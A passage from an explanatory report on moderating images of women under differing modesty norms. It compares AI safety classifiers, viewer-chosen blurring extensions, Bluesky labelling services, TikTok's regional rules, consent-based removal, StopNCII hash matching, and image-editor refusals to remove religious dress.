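| Nemotron-3.5-Safety | yes | yes |
| Shieldstral | yes | yes |
| SingGuard | yes | yes |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did best in Calvi and colleagues' test of adaptability, with an F1 of 94.1% against Shieldstral's 91.3%. But that test used only text. Shieldstral's image results come from benchmarks with their own fixed definitions, and its image training used questions about 14 kinds of content, including nudity, violence and hate. The test therefore gives little reason to expect Shieldstral to correctly apply an unfamiliar rule about dress to a photograph.

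A text-only model could still help if another model described the picture first. It could apply the family's rule to "a woman in a sleeveless dress, hair uncovered, at an indoor party", along with information about the audience and consent. But if the description left out her hair, the text-only model could not apply any rule that depended on it.

### A filter built for one culture

The alternative is to train a separate model on one culture's norms. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) did this with *FanarGuard*, a filter for chatbot answers in Arabic and English. It reads a question and an answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 5 on harmlessness and, separately, on fit with Arab culture. It doesn't accept images.

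Most of the cultural judgement came from AI models. The team had language models write questions on sensitive topics and then answer them, sometimes with instructions to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values and sometimes to reflect Western liberal ones. A panel of model judges rated the answers using a rubric that named modesty, gender roles and family honour. The training label was the lowest rating any judge gave rather than the majority rating, so a single strict judge could decide it.

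Three annotators, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, rated 1,448 pairs of questions and answers. FanarGuard's ratings differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points, while each annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people more closely than people agree with one another. But the comparison favours the filter, because an average of three ratings is steadier than an average of two. The filter did worse than the annotators on the other measure of agreement, scoring 0.54 to their 0.64.

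FanarGuard came closer to the annotators than the individual AI judges, whose average error was 0.91. So training may capture a community's view better than instructions alone. But part of the gain could come from combining the judges, since FanarGuard learned from the whole panel, while each judge was scored alone.

Specialising in one culture also means choosing which disagreements within it to ignore. Fatehkia and colleagues chose topics on which Arab and Western answers differ sharply, and say they did not try to capture differences among Arabic-speaking communities. The topics include inheritance and male guardianship but not dress or photographs. All three annotators had doctorates and none lived in the Gulf. The rubric gives the highest marks to answers that uphold family and religious values, so an answer that supported a woman who had stopped veiling would probably lose points.

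### Following a rule and agreeing with a community

PolicyShiftBench tests whether a model follows a rule, and FanarGuard's human ratings test whether a filter agrees with people. A model can follow a rule and still disagree with people if the rule is wrong. Jang and colleagues gave their regional judges a paragraph of local knowledge instead of a strict rule, but a model played every judge, so it is also unclear whether those judgments agree with people's.

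Suppose a model gives the answer its written rule requires with probability f, and the rule gives the answer that a randomly chosen member of the community would give with probability q. If the two kinds of error are independent and every answer is yes or no, the model agrees with that person with probability

fq + (1 − f)(1 − q).

The second term covers cases where the model breaks a bad rule and happens to be right. The table uses invented values.

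| | Model follows rule (f) | Rule matches person (q) | Model matches person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| Perfect model, same rule | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Same model, better rule | 90% | 90% | 82% |

In this example, a better rule helps four times as much as a perfect model. How good the rule can get depends on how much people in the community agree.

To test how well a model applies a written definition of modesty, researchers could ask women from one community to write a rule, then compare the women's own judgements of images with the rule and with the model's answers under it. The published evidence covers only parts of this comparison. Some models now change their verdict on an image fairly reliably when the policy changes, but mostly under policies like those they were trained on. No test has yet shown that a model can judge a photograph of a woman without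 her headscarf the way the women it is meant to protect would.

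## Product design: who sets the filter and who can ask for removal

Even without a model that judges such photographs well, a platform can let viewers choose a rule for their own screens and let the woman in a picture ask for its removal. A viewer's filter can work from the image alone because the viewer has already decided what to avoid. A removal request also gives the platform the word of the person shown, which it can't get from the image.

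### Filters that viewers choose

HaramBlur is a free browser extension that blurs pictures and videos a Muslim user may consider *haram*, or forbidden. The project's website, *AI-Powered Protection from Haram Content*, reports more than 60,000 active users and quotes the Quranic verse that tells believing men to lower their gaze. According to Ecosyste.ms' *HaramBlur Extension*, which reproduces the project's documentation, the extension combines a face detector with a nudity classifier. Users choose which gender to blur, how strict the detection should be, and whether hovering over a picture unblurs it. The developer, Alganzory, writes in *HaramBlur* that all processing happens in the browser.

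Similar extensions apply different rules. Chrome Web Store's *Noor-ul-Basar* describes a filter that blurs men from the navel to the knees and women everywhere except the face, hands and feet. Chrome Web Store's *Haya Shield* describes one that sorts people by apparent gender and has a strict mode that blurs everybody. The table applies these descriptions to four pictures, though the software's actual results could differ.

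| Picture | HaramBlur, set to blur women | Noor-ul-Basar | Haya Shield, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirtless male runner in short shorts | shown, unless the nudity classifier reacts | blurred, because his thighs show | blurred |
| Cousin at the wedding party in Riyadh | blurred | blurred, because her neck and arms show | blurred |
| The same woman in an abaya and headscarf | blurred | probably shown | blurred |
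| Two men in suits | shown | shown | blurred |

All three extensions would hide the wedding picture, which is clean under Hive's definitions. HaramBlur and Haya Shield would do so by filtering broadly, which hides a great many other pictures too. Hiding so much is more acceptable in a viewer's own filter than on a whole platform, because it mostly affects the person who switched the filter on, and that person can switch it off. It still affects other people to some extent. For example, an employer who looks through job applicants' profiles with women blurred will see only the men's faces.

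None of these filters protects the cousin, because her brother's colleagues are unlikely to have one installed.

Some services have people label content in advance. Film-skipping services such as VidAngel tag scenes, and viewers choose which tags to skip, including immodesty. This works for films because thousands of viewers share the cost of tagging each one, but tagging every snapshot on a social network would be too expensive. Some filters for Haredi Jews allow only approved content. They let little through by mistake, but they also cut users off from much of the internet.

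### Community filters on Bluesky

On Bluesky, a community can write a rule once for all its members, because independent services can add their own labels to posts alongside those from the company's built-in service. Each service can name and describe a label, decide whether it covers the whole post or only the picture, and set a default of hide, warn or ignore. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that users can change the setting for each type of post. The AT Protocol's rules also let a service redefine most of the standard labels for its own use, so a modesty service could apply "nudity" to bare arms.

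Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* gives the reason for this design: "No single company can get online safety right for every country". The company set aside $10,000 for grants of $500 each and has stopped taking applications. A $500 grant would buy labels for about 35 pictures at the rate the DIVE researchers paid their raters. A modesty service would therefore need volunteers or someone else's classifier.

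Blacksky runs a moderation service for Black users on the network but still depends on Bluesky's labels. According to Blacksky, its feed automatically drops anything that Bluesky's AI-based labeller has marked. Bluesky bases those labels on Hive's scores, so if Hive's underwear score triggers a label on the picture of the woman running in a sports bra, Blacksky's feed drops it too. EFF says that users of the official app can't opt out of Bluesky's defaults entirely. Bluesky calls its system "stackable", and stacking filters makes it easier for a community to tighten Bluesky's moderation than to loosen it.

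Labels on Bluesky are also public, which allowed Singh and colleagues to collect them. A service that labelled uncovered hair would publish a running list of pictures of bareheaded women, which the Iranian police could read. A filter that runs on the viewer's device does not create such a list.

### TikTok's rules by country

A platform can also set the norm itself, country by country. In September 2019 The Guardian reported on internal documents in which TikTok had done this for places it considered conservative. PinkNews' *TikTok censored all positive LGBT content in countries deemed conservative* (2019) lists some of what the rules banned in Turkey, all of which was legal there. Same-sex couples could not hold hands, touch or kiss, and users could not post news, music or television about gay groups. The rules also banned alcohol and depictions of "non-Islamic gods".

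Dazed reports that TikTok's rules for Turkey banned criticism of President Erdoğan. PinkNews says the ban on gay content was part of a "strict" set of rules for several countries, while Dazed says it was written for Turkey, so it is unclear how widely TikTok applied it.

Thalen, in *TikTok censors LGBTQ content in certain countries*, mentions that the documents also banned partly naked buttocks and videos that showed more than a third of the length of a woman's cleavage. Unlike these rules about skin, the ban on holding hands concerns who a person is shown with, as does the norm that some Pakistani families apply to a woman photographed next to a boy. A platform that enforced every norm of this kind on a whole country would have to hide pictures that gay couples had happily posted of themselves. It could protect the woman and leave the couples alone by acting on such norms only when the person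 shown objected.

TikTok replied in 2019 that the Turkish rules were no longer in use. A year later one of its executives, Theo Bertram, apologised to a committee of British MPs, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He said that the company had once kept videos by LGBT and disabled users from going viral, to protect those users from bullying, and had since dropped the policy everywhere. This explanation doesn't fit the Turkish rules, which banned content outright and named "promotion of homosexuality" as a reason. An MP, John Nicolson, also pointed out that a man who posts a video of himself dancing with his boyfriend isn't worried about bullying.

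Bertram told the MPs that TikTok now removed such content only when the police legally required it to remove a specific video. BBC News' *TikTok admits restricting some LGBT hashtags* (2020) describes broader restrictions. An Australian think tank had found that hashtags such as "gay" in Russian and Arabic led to no videos. TikTok said it had restricted some terms to comply with local laws, others because people mainly used them to find pornography, and some by mistake. Restrictions meant to block pornography therefore also hid ordinary posts by gay people. Bertram gave the MPs a similar example, a filter against the word "sex" that had also blocked "sex change".

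TikTok still varies its rules by region, but it now says so publicly. TikTok (2025) promised more information about how it applies its policies in different places. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces the guidelines that took effect in September 2025. They state that ideas about clothing and body exposure vary across cultures and that the company will "reflect local norms in how we apply these rules" while upholding human rights standards. When TikTok removes a post, it also gives the user a reason and allows an appeal.

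That is an improvement on a secret list, but a user in Istanbul can't tell from this wording which clothes TikTok treats differently in Turkey. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice if a local rule went further than the law again.

### ChatGPT in the Emirates and age ratings by region

AI companies have started to make similar choices. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would use the local dialect and might include local content restrictions. OpenAI would further train an existing model instead of building a new one. One person involved said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

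The public would keep the global version. OpenAI planned to restrict it where Emirati law required and to tell users when it did so. In Albergotti's example, a user asks about gay rights and is told that local law forbids the answer. Such a notice would at least show people what the state had banned, unlike TikTok's empty hashtags. The report is about text, so it doesn't establish whether an Emirati version would treat pictures of women differently.

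The International Age Rating Coalition, a group of rating bodies for games and apps, separates describing a product's content from judging it. A developer answers one questionnaire about what the product contains, and each region's rating body applies its own rule to the answers. The same game can therefore get a higher age rating in one country than in another.

A questionnaire of this kind could serve several modesty norms if it asked about hair and sleeves. It works for games because a developer can describe the content and has a reason to answer honestly. A man who posts his former wife's picture to shame her doesn't know every norm and doesn't want to cooperate. The ratings also apply to a whole region, so strict and relaxed families in the same city see the same rating.

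### From report to removal

If a stranger posts the wedding picture publicly, the cousin needs the platform to take it down. The table compares a typical removal process with the changes that Chayn wants.

| Step | Common practice | What Chayn wants |
|---|---|---|
| Report | choose a fixed category | explain in free text what the harm is and what should happen |
| While waiting | the picture stays up | the platform suspends it |
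| Review | a moderator applies the content rules | removal if the person shown did not consent |
| After removal | software may look for copies | the platform can also certify for the police that the post existed |
| Appeal | the user asks for another review | the woman takes an active part and can share updates with someone she trusts |

Letting people explain their reports in their own words could make a large difference. Suppose the cousin writes, "I wear a headscarf in public, I sent this only to my sisters, and now my brother's colleagues have it." The platform would then know her norms, whom she agreed to share the image with, and who has it now. A language model could use that to move her report up the queue. But anyone could make up such a sentence, so the platform would still have to check who wrote it.

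Whether to suspend the picture during the review depends on how often reports are justified. Let p be the chance that a report is justified, h the harm done by each hour that a harmful picture stays up, and c the cost of each hour that the platform wrongly hides a harmless one. Suspension is worthwhile if

ph > (1 − p)c.

If two thirds of reports are justified, the platform should suspend a picture whenever h is more than half of c. If only 5% are justified, as might happen with a protest video that a government's supporters want removed, it should do so only if h is more than 19 times c. A sensible rule would suspend pictures of private people at once and leave pictures of public events up until a moderator has reviewed them. It would also allow only one suspension per complaint. Otherwise, if each review took a day, seven reports could keep a protest video offline for a week.

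Chayn also wants platforms to employ culturally informed moderators. Consent-based removal would make their cultural knowledge less important, because a moderator would no longer have to decide whether a picture was shameful in Lahore. One survivor, Amna, told Chayn, "if it's a problem to me, it's a problem to me." Local knowledge would still help moderators judge which reports are urgent and how to contact a woman safely.

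If the platform refuses to remove the content, the woman may need help from an outside organisation, such as the sister service of Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline. TikTok reports that hundreds of organisations use its channel for expert partners. Chayn wants companies to fund such partners, partly to pay for therapy, and to display the partners' logos so that women know whom to ask.

### Finding copies with a hash

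A removed picture often comes back from another account. Hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of images, can catch such copies. StopNCII.org, a tool that Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, uses two kinds of hash, according to its *FAQ*. For photographs it uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, which give similar pictures similar hashes. PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to 256 broad patterns of light and dark and writes a 1 or a 0 for each. To compare two hashes, a computer counts the positions at which they differ:

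match if d(h₁, h₂) ≤ T.

Here d is the number of positions where two hashes differ, and T is the largest d the platform accepts. The hashes 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, so d = 1. The next table uses T = 31 and invented values of d.

| Picture compared with the original | Positions that differ, out of 256 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | yes |
| Copy saved at lower quality | 8 | yes |
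| Copy with a strong colour filter | 40 | no |
| Copy cropped to the woman's face | 110 | no |
| Unrelated picture | about 128 | no |

A higher limit would catch the filtered copy but would also make false matches more likely. For videos, StopNCII uses MD5, a hash that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Trimming a second off a clip gives it a new hash, so the woman has to submit the new version as well. The tool doesn't cover encrypted services such as WhatsApp.

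The wedding picture doesn't qualify for StopNCII because it shows too little, even though the service's *Create Your Case* form accepts partial nudity, such as breasts covered by underwear. The form also excludes audio recordings and screenshots of text conversations. Pakistani women told Chayn that people had used both against them. Take It Down, the equivalent service for people who were under 18 in the picture, has a similar limit, according to NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children that runs it, so a schoolgirl photographed without her headscarf can't use either service.

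StopNCII can't check pictures because they never leave the user's device, so the cousin could submit a hash of the wedding picture anyway, but it wouldn't help her. *How StopNCII.org Works* explains that when a platform finds a match, it removes the picture only if the picture breaks the platform's own policy on intimate image abuse. Extending the tool would therefore require the participating companies to change their policies, but not the matching software.

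A hash also doesn't identify who is posting. If platforms blocked every copy of the wedding picture, they would also block the one the cousin lets her sister post to an account that only female relatives can see. The cousin could list accounts that may post it, but she would have to give the system her relatives' names, and StopNCII avoids collecting even her own.

### False reports and reports from relatives

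Companies often ask Chayn about false reports. Part of its answer is that a woman who simply dislikes how she looks in a picture has a good enough reason to have it removed. This works for portraits but less well for group photographs. If 40 wedding guests appear in a picture and each has an independent 2% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

More than half of such pictures would come down. Blurring the face of the guest who objects would often be fairer to the other 39. Chayn already wants platforms to offer face-blurring before people post.

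To detect malicious reporting campaigns, Chayn suggests checking each account's history, since trolls tend to report many pictures of unrelated people. That would catch a lone troll but could miss a thousand government supporters who each report one protest video. A platform could watch for sudden bursts of reports about a single post, but a real victim's friends may produce the same pattern. Some of Chayn's participants said platforms act only after many people report a picture, which gives the victim's friends a reason to report it too. TikTok's guidelines forbid encouraging others to report an account falsely, but moderators still have to work out which reports are false.

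Reports from other people are useful because friends and relatives often see a picture before the woman in it does. But relatives can also use reports to control her. A brother could report a picture that his sister posted herself and claim to be acting for her. Chayn proposes that the platform contact the person shown, if she has an account, and ask whether she wants the picture removed. A simple addition would be to reject other people's requests to remove pictures she posted from her own account.

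Contacting her is also risky. If she uses a borrowed phone, her father could see a message about a circulating picture before she does. The platform could send a neutral notice and show the details only after she logs in, but that fails if a relative knows her password. StopNCII accepts submissions only from the person shown, which prevents controlling relatives from submitting but also excludes women who can't safely use a phone. It refers those women to support services.

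Relatives can misuse viewers' filters too. A husband could install HaramBlur on his wife's laptop, rather than his own, to limit what she sees. Parents have a stronger claim to set filters for small children than for a 17-year-old girl, who may need to read about contraception or forced marriage. A filter could always allow access to support services and show the user that it is on. These measures wouldn't stop someone who controls the whole device, but they would make secret control harder.

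### News, protest and reviewers' time

Chayn would set a higher threshold for removing pictures of public figures and make allowances for news and art. These exceptions help a minister's critics, but a woman at a protest usually isn't a public figure. She may want her face removed because the police are looking for her, while a reporter needs the picture to show what the police did. Blurring her face would meet both needs, unless the story depends on who she is.

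Platforms already make similar exceptions to rules about nudity. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* allows some images of bare breasts in acts of protest where the intent is clear. It also gives viewers' cultural background as a reason for restricting nudity in general. Meta therefore asks its moderators to weigh offence to viewers against political speech, at least when a picture shows nudity.

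Each exception takes reviewers' time. TikTok lets software remove posts automatically where violations are "most clear-cut, such as nudity", but a post rarely makes clear whether a woman consented. Suppose a platform gets 100,000 consent reports a day. If a reviewer needs five minutes per report to confirm who is in the picture and rule out an exception, the platform needs about 1,200 people working seven hours a day. If reviewers must also investigate whether the woman is in danger, as they do under Meta's rule on outing, and each report takes 30 minutes in total, the platform needs about 7,100 people.

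These figures are invented, but they show why a consent rule could cover more pictures than a harm-based rule and still be cheaper to run. The savings would shrink if the easier process attracted many more reports.

### Should image editors leave religious dress alone?

Hash matching does little to stop edited pictures, because someone with an image editor can make a new fake, with a new hash, each time a platform blocks one. Companies that offer image editors would prevent more fakes by refusing the edit. After the Grok scandal, xAI restricted edits that put real people into revealing clothing. A company could extend such a rule to religious dress by refusing to remove a headscarf, niqab or turban from a real person in an uploaded photograph.

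An editor would have to recognise religious dress, which can look like other clothing. A woman may wear a headscarf for her faith, for warmth or to cover hair loss from chemotherapy. The editor could avoid guessing by refusing every edit that uncovers hair, but many of these edits are harmless. For the table, we assume that 10,000 edits a day would uncover hair and that 500 of them remove religious dress. The narrow rule recognises 90% of those 500 and mistakes 3% of the other hats, hoods and scarves for religious dress.

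| Rule | Religious removals refused | Other edits refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse any edit that uncovers hair | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Refuse to remove apparent religious dress | 450 | 285 | 61% |

The narrow rule seems workable on these numbers. When it wrongly blocks an edit, such as taking a bobble hat off someone in a holiday photograph, the user loses very little. The broad rule would annoy so many people that a company would probably drop it.

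Determined abusers could get around either rule. They could ask the editor to add a new hairstyle rather than remove a scarf, so it can't rely on the wording of the request. They could also run an open model on their own computers, where a company's rules don't apply. Either rule would still stop casual abuse like that seen on X.

The company could refuse to add or remove religious dress in pictures, to stop people from mocking a woman who has given up the hijab by editing one onto her picture. It would then need to exempt shops that let customers try on scarves virtually.

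People who edit their own photographs need one too. A woman who no longer veils may want her old pictures to match how she looks now. The company could ask her for a live selfie to compare with the photograph, but that means processing her face, and a husband could make her sit for the selfie, so some women would reasonably prefer that the company refuse the edit.
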